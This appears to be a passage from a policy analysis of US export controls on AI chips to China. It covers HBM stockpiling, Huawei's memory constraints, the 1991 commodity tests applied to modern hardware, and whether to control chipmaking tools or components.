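| Advanced packaging | TSMC and ASE (Taiwan), Amkor and Intel (United States) | Short, but easing |
| Interconnect | Nvidia and Broadcom (United States), with TSMC making many of the chips | Optical parts and circuit boards scarce |

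The list of suppliers could become even shorter. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report by The Information that TSMC is considering making a new type of advanced memory at Nvidia's request. If it does, TSMC will have a large role in three of the four stages and a small one in the fourth.

### What limits output in China

Huawei designs China's best-known AI processors, the Ascend series, and its main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled HBM. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

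Chinese factories seem to have more spare capacity for processors than for memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, from Chiam and colleagues' research firm, forecast that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Making millions of Ascend dies (the bare pieces of silicon that go into a processor) each month would take at most 20,000 of these. But this is a forecast of capacity, and SMIC's yields are low, so many of the chips on those wafers will not work. SMIC must also divide its wafers among several customers. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* argues that SMIC's capacity and yields will decide how many processors Cambricon, a smaller rival of Huawei, can make. Memory is probably the main limit on Huawei's production, but it may not be for other companies.

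CXMT is China's best hope for its own HBM, which is built from DRAM memory chips. SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM* calls it the country's leading DRAM maker. Mujtaba reports in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT had trouble developing HBM3 and delayed it to the second half of 2026. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3 in 2022. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory output to grow through 2030, at which point the weaker performance of Huawei's processors would become the main problem. It expects them to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's.

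China is short of HBM largely because of policy, since the three big memory makers cannot freely sell it there. But imported AI processors come with HBM attached. American officials had approved 879,868 AI chips for China by May 2026. If these were all Nvidia H200s, with six stacks of HBM each, they would contain about 5.3 million stacks. The United States can therefore considerably relieve China's memory shortage by approving processors, without changing its control on memory.

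### The 1991 tests, applied today

The National Academies subpanel on computers regarded a product as a commodity, and not worth controlling, if it met six of eight tests. The table applies these tests to four modern products, using rough prices. An AI processor costs about $25,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung sent China 7 million HBM stacks for $1.4 billion in December 2024, or $200 each, though current stacks surely cost more. A rack-scale system, such as Nvidia's NVL72, connects 72 processors closely enough to work as one machine. At $30,000 each, the processors alone would cost over $2 million. An EUV machine costs more than $200 million, and ASML, its Dutch maker, ships about 50 a year.

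| Test | AI processor | HBM stack | Rack-scale system | EUV machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million made | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Under $25,000 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Two source countries outside the controls | No | No | No | No |
| Wide distribution | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Substitutes exist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Under one cubic metre | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No special qualifications to buy | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
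| No service, or others can provide it | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| **Tests met** | **6** | **5–7** | **2–3** | **0–1** |

In the subpanel's terms, the EUV machine is a "high-walls" product, and an even clearer example than the supercomputers of 1991. The rack falls in the middle. It is too expensive and bulky to be a commodity, but a million processors would fill nearly 14,000 racks, far more than the tens or hundreds of machines that officials could hope to track one by one, and smugglers can take racks apart.

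The AI processor barely qualifies as a commodity, and HBM probably does too. The 1991 standard therefore implies that Washington should stop trying to control AI processors, but this is hard to accept because companies applied for licences to send China 3.4 million of them. They would probably not have applied if Chinese buyers could get as many as they wanted through smugglers.

Part of the problem is that some tests are out of date. American consumer prices have risen about 2.4-fold since 1991, so the $25,000 limit would be about $60,000 today, and with that limit the processor would pass a seventh test. CoCom no longer exists, so the test for source countries has to refer to countries outside the current controls. It should also count what China makes for itself, but treating Huawei as a source equivalent to Nvidia would be misleading because Huawei produces so much less.

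The tests also leave out rental and quantity. They measure how easily a buyer can get one unit. One personal computer was useful in 1991, but a leading AI developer needs hundreds of thousands of processors. Suppose smugglers send 100,000 processors in 200 shipments of 500, and customs officers stop 2 per cent of shipments at random. The chance that all 200 get through is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent, so officials will almost certainly learn that the trade exists. But the buyer still receives about 98,000 processors, unless investigators can trace the rest of the network from the shipments they catch.

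The most important change is to the test of numbers made, because a product made by the million may now come from only a few suppliers. In 1991 such a product usually came from many factories in many countries, so a buyer refused by one supplier could go to another. Today TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI processors, even though they number in the millions, and HBM comes from the three companies that supply it. A smuggler could carry a valuable amount of HBM by hand, but very few companies can make it, and according to Chiam and colleagues, a bit of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary memory. Governments therefore have to judge the part separately from the means of making it, because the part may be a commodity while the factory depends on some of the most controllable machines ever built.

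Huawei got around the controls to stockpile over 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The stockpile supported about two years of production. A diverted chipmaking tool could have kept making dies for much longer.

### The HBM stockpile

The United States restricted HBM in December 2024, 26 months after its first broad controls on AI chips. Chinese companies stockpiled it in the meantime. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the same month as the new rule. Wccftech's *China's AI Accelerator Industry Is Nothing Without Access to Foreign HBM* puts Samsung's total shipments before the control at 11.4 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* provides indirect evidence of the stockpiling, estimating that about 38 per cent of the world's HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024 did not go to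 any of the four American designers it tracks. This figure is a remainder and could include modelling errors, but a Chinese rush to buy would explain it.

By a rough calculation, the stockpile would have run out around the end of 2025. A large AI processor needs about eight stacks, so 11.4 million stacks would be enough for 1.4 million processors. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei shipped about 507,000 in 2024 and was on course for 805,000 in 2025, or 1.3 million over the two years. This calculation leaves out Huawei's Chinese rivals, which also needed memory, and some of Huawei's processors used fewer than eight stacks. But the timing fits Epoch AI's view that memory was Huawei's main constraint in 2026. The delay in restricting HBM seems to have given Huawei about a year of supply after the rule came in.

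This looks more like a blunder in hindsight than it did at the time. In October 2022 Chinese companies could still buy good AI processors with memory already attached, including the versions Nvidia made for them, so they had less need to buy memory stacks separately. That need grew once Washington had restricted the finished processors and Huawei was trying to replace them. Controls can move the target's bottleneck, so officials who wait for a shortage to appear before acting will be late.

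Even so, the HBM control worked better than its late start suggests. China lost access to a part it could not yet make well, and two years later it still does not have enough.

### The link-speed limit

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached both of two limits. One was a calculating speed equal to 4,800 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure introduced later. The other was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 was just over the limit for calculation and exactly at the limit for data exchange. Nvidia slowed the chip's links to 400 gigabytes a second, left its calculating speed alone and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the faster H100, whose links ran at 900 gigabytes a second, and called that version the H800.

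Slower links matter because the chips training a large model have to exchange results constantly. Suppose H100s spend 80 per cent of each training step calculating and 20 per cent exchanging data. The H800's links take 900 ÷ 400 = 2.25 times as long, so the step takes 0.8 + (0.2 × 2.25) = 1.25 times as long. A buyer could make up for this with about 25 per cent more chips, or fewer if the chips calculated and communicated at the same time. Even a chip that did nothing but communicate would take only 2.25 times as long. The estimate that a Chinese firm might need three H800s to match one H100 is therefore too high, unless it includes some other handicap or the extra communication that comes with using more chips.

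In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link limit, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. BIS also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, to stop companies from avoiding the controls by selling several small chips in place of one large one. These changes stopped sales of the A800 and H800, and Nvidia responded with the H20. The H20 was slow enough at calculation to fall below the new limits, but it had the H100's full link speed and plenty of fast memory, which made it good at running finished models, a task that depends heavily on memory. When Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the licence requirement covered chips with the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two.

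CoCom's performance measures also missed things that mattered, including how well computers passed data to each other. In 1991, the National Academies subpanel proposed a separate measure for networks, with a limit that would rise as the technology improved. BIS's AI chip controls included a limit on how fast chips could exchange data from the beginning, but they covered only chips that exceeded both that limit and the one on computing performance, so a designer could avoid the controls by getting below either one.

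BIS took a year to fix this, which was quick by CoCom's standards, but Chinese companies could buy A800s and H800s during that year.

### Five predictions

Any fixed performance limit is likely to become outdated quickly. CoCom's supercomputer limit rose 15-fold in a decade while computing power per dollar grew perhaps 180-fold, and eventually ordinary workstations counted as supercomputers. A similar problem arose with AI chips almost immediately. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, exceeded the October 2023 limit, and the company made a slower version for China. The November 2026 limit on rented computing power, 12 million units of TPP, equals about 760 H100s but only about 330 B200s, the model that followed roughly two years later.

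The best counterexample is the 4,800 limit, which has hardly changed since 2022 and still matters. Chinese buyers cannot easily get better chips elsewhere, so the limit leaves them further behind each time Nvidia improves its products. An old limit seems to become unenforceable when many suppliers make the product, but stricter when only a few do.

The HBM stockpile supports the prediction that control lists will lag behind bottlenecks. CoCom's list reviews could be several years apart, and American officials took more than three years to publish a supercomputer definition that Congress had ordered. BIS restricted rented computing power about four years after its first chip controls. But the HBM control was arguably early. Epoch AI dates the worldwide memory bottleneck to 2025, so BIS acted just before it. The control was late only relative to Chinese companies, which had already seen that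 they would need the memory.

Small, numerous parts should leak more than large tools that need regular service. Goodman and colleagues judged microprocessors practically uncontrollable but found few cases of secretly acquired supercomputers. More recently, journalists have traced $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips and Wccftech has described "grey channels" for HBM, but nobody has reported a smuggled EUV machine. The main reason to doubt this prediction is that the Soviet bloc acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment, some of it legally. Size and servicing also offer little protection if the supplier is willing to cheat, as Toshiba Machine was when it delivered tools weighing over 100 tonnes to the bloc and then serviced them.

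Raw counts of smuggled or stolen hardware make this prediction look safer than it is. If chip designers make about 4 million AI processors a year, 40,000 smuggled ones are 1 per cent of the total. With about 50 EUV machines made a year, one stolen machine would be 2 per cent of the total, and it could work for a decade or more.

Tool controls will probably stay in force longer than product controls. CoCom's record supports this only moderately. Its members released simple personal computers in 1985 and many more computers in 1990, and in 1984 they tightened controls on manufacturing know-how while loosening those on finished machines. But CoCom ended in 1994, so its record doesn't show how long the tool controls would have lasted. The recent evidence is clearer. The ban on Nvidia's H20 lasted about four months, while Chinese companies still cannot buy an EUV machine. Chip-design software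 is an exception. A factory's customers need it as much as the factory needs its machines, yet Washington restricted it in late May 2025 and released it in early July. Washington can also release software without an ally's consent, whereas an EUV sale would need the Dutch government's.

An ally is likely to resist most where its own firms lose sales. Britain fought for its computer maker ICL, West Germany had machine-tool makers to protect, and several allies defied Reagan over pipeline orders. More recently, the Dutch government stayed out of the dispute over ASML's older machines, and Japan resisted limits on its chemicals. The strongest counterexample is the Netherlands' block on EUV sales to China, which hurts ASML, one of its most important companies. American pressure on the Dutch weakens this counterexample.

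Shortages should make allies easier to persuade, because a supplier with more orders than it can fill loses little by giving up one market. SK Hynix and Samsung can sell all their HBM to American designers, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* forecasts little relief from SK Hynix's new plants before late 2027. South Korean opposition to the HBM control should therefore stay fairly mild until the shortage ends, and then grow.

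The table gives a result that would count heavily against each prediction.

| Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Fixed limits age quickly | At the end of 2029 the 12-million limit is unchanged, and reaching it still takes more than half as many of the newest chips as in November 2026 |
| Lists follow bottlenecks late | Governments restrict the next part China runs short of before its companies have stockpiled three months' extra supply |
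| Small parts leak more than large serviced tools | Smugglers get at least one EUV machine a year into China, while about 1 per cent or less of AI processors leak |
| Tool controls last longer | The Netherlands licenses EUV sales to China while Washington still bars Nvidia's best processors |
| Allies resist most where their firms lose sales | HBM becomes plentiful, Samsung and SK Hynix need Chinese customers again, and South Korea's government keeps supporting the ban without American pressure |

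The result for allies would be the hardest to judge, because governments rarely reveal how much pressure they are under.

### Move the controls or hold them?

Governments could move controls with the bottleneck, restricting packaging when packaging is scarce and memory when memory is scarce. Or they could keep strict controls on a few tools that change slowly, largely for the reasons the National Academies subpanel gave for exempting manufacturing equipment from its expiry dates.

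When moving the controls works, it takes effect quickly. A company without memory cannot finish its processors this year, however many dies it has. Such a control is useful for roughly the time the target needs to learn to make the part itself, minus the time its stockpile lasts. If Chinese producers catch up in HBM around 2029, about five years after the control began, and the stockpile lasts one year, the control will have been useful for about four years. By the end of the 1980s, few of CoCom's controls on finished computers could have stayed useful for that long.

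But the same policy would give poor results for interconnect today. Broadcom is short of optical components and printed circuit boards, and Chinese companies are among the world's largest makers of both. A control would deny China only things it can already make, and China could respond by withholding parts that American data centres need. Officials who simply followed the shortages would miss that a stage can limit production without being a chokepoint that export controls can exploit.

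Governments would also have to move fast. The packaging shortage that Epoch AI describes was at its worst for perhaps half a year, and CoCom needed longer than that just to negotiate a list review. If governments had begun talks on packaging when the shortage appeared, they might have agreed on a rule around the time designers began to worry about memory. Each new listing also gives buyers a reason to stock up on whatever might be listed next, and gives another ally's companies a reason to complain.

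Keeping controls on tools avoids most of this. The same lithography machines are used to make both processors and memory. TSMC needs EUV machines for advanced processors, and SK Hynix's customers have offered to pay for EUV machines to increase its memory output. Tools also stay useful for longer than the chips they make. TSMC is converting equipment from its 5-nanometre lines to make 3-nanometre chips, and says a new process takes five to seven years from development to mass production. A control on a tool can therefore affect several generations of processor, and BIS doesn't have to guess which performance measure Nvidia will design around next.

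Tool controls, however, act slowly. Blocking the sale of a machine to China in 2026 reduces Chinese output mostly from 2028 onwards, and the machines China already has keep running. SMIC made 5-nanometre processors with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools, many of which Chinese companies bought before the Dutch restricted them. Tool controls also don't stop China from buying or renting finished processors. The choice of what to control therefore depends heavily on how soon advanced AI becomes dangerous, or decisive for military power. Someone who expects that within two years should care mainly about processors and memory, but tools matter more if it is ten years away.

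On the evidence so far, controls on chipmaking tools are a better foundation than controls on parts, which should be added selectively. A part is worth controlling if a few friendly countries supply it, if China is years from making its own, and if governments can agree on a rule before buyers stockpile it. HBM met only the first two conditions in 2024, but restricting it was still worthwhile. Optical components and circuit boards don't meet the first condition. Advanced packaging is a doubtful candidate because several companies offer it and the shortage is easing.

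Controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) achieve little if Washington also licenses the export of hundreds of thousands of finished processors. Each processor comes with an advanced logic chip and several stacks of HBM already packaged together, and neither control applies to it.
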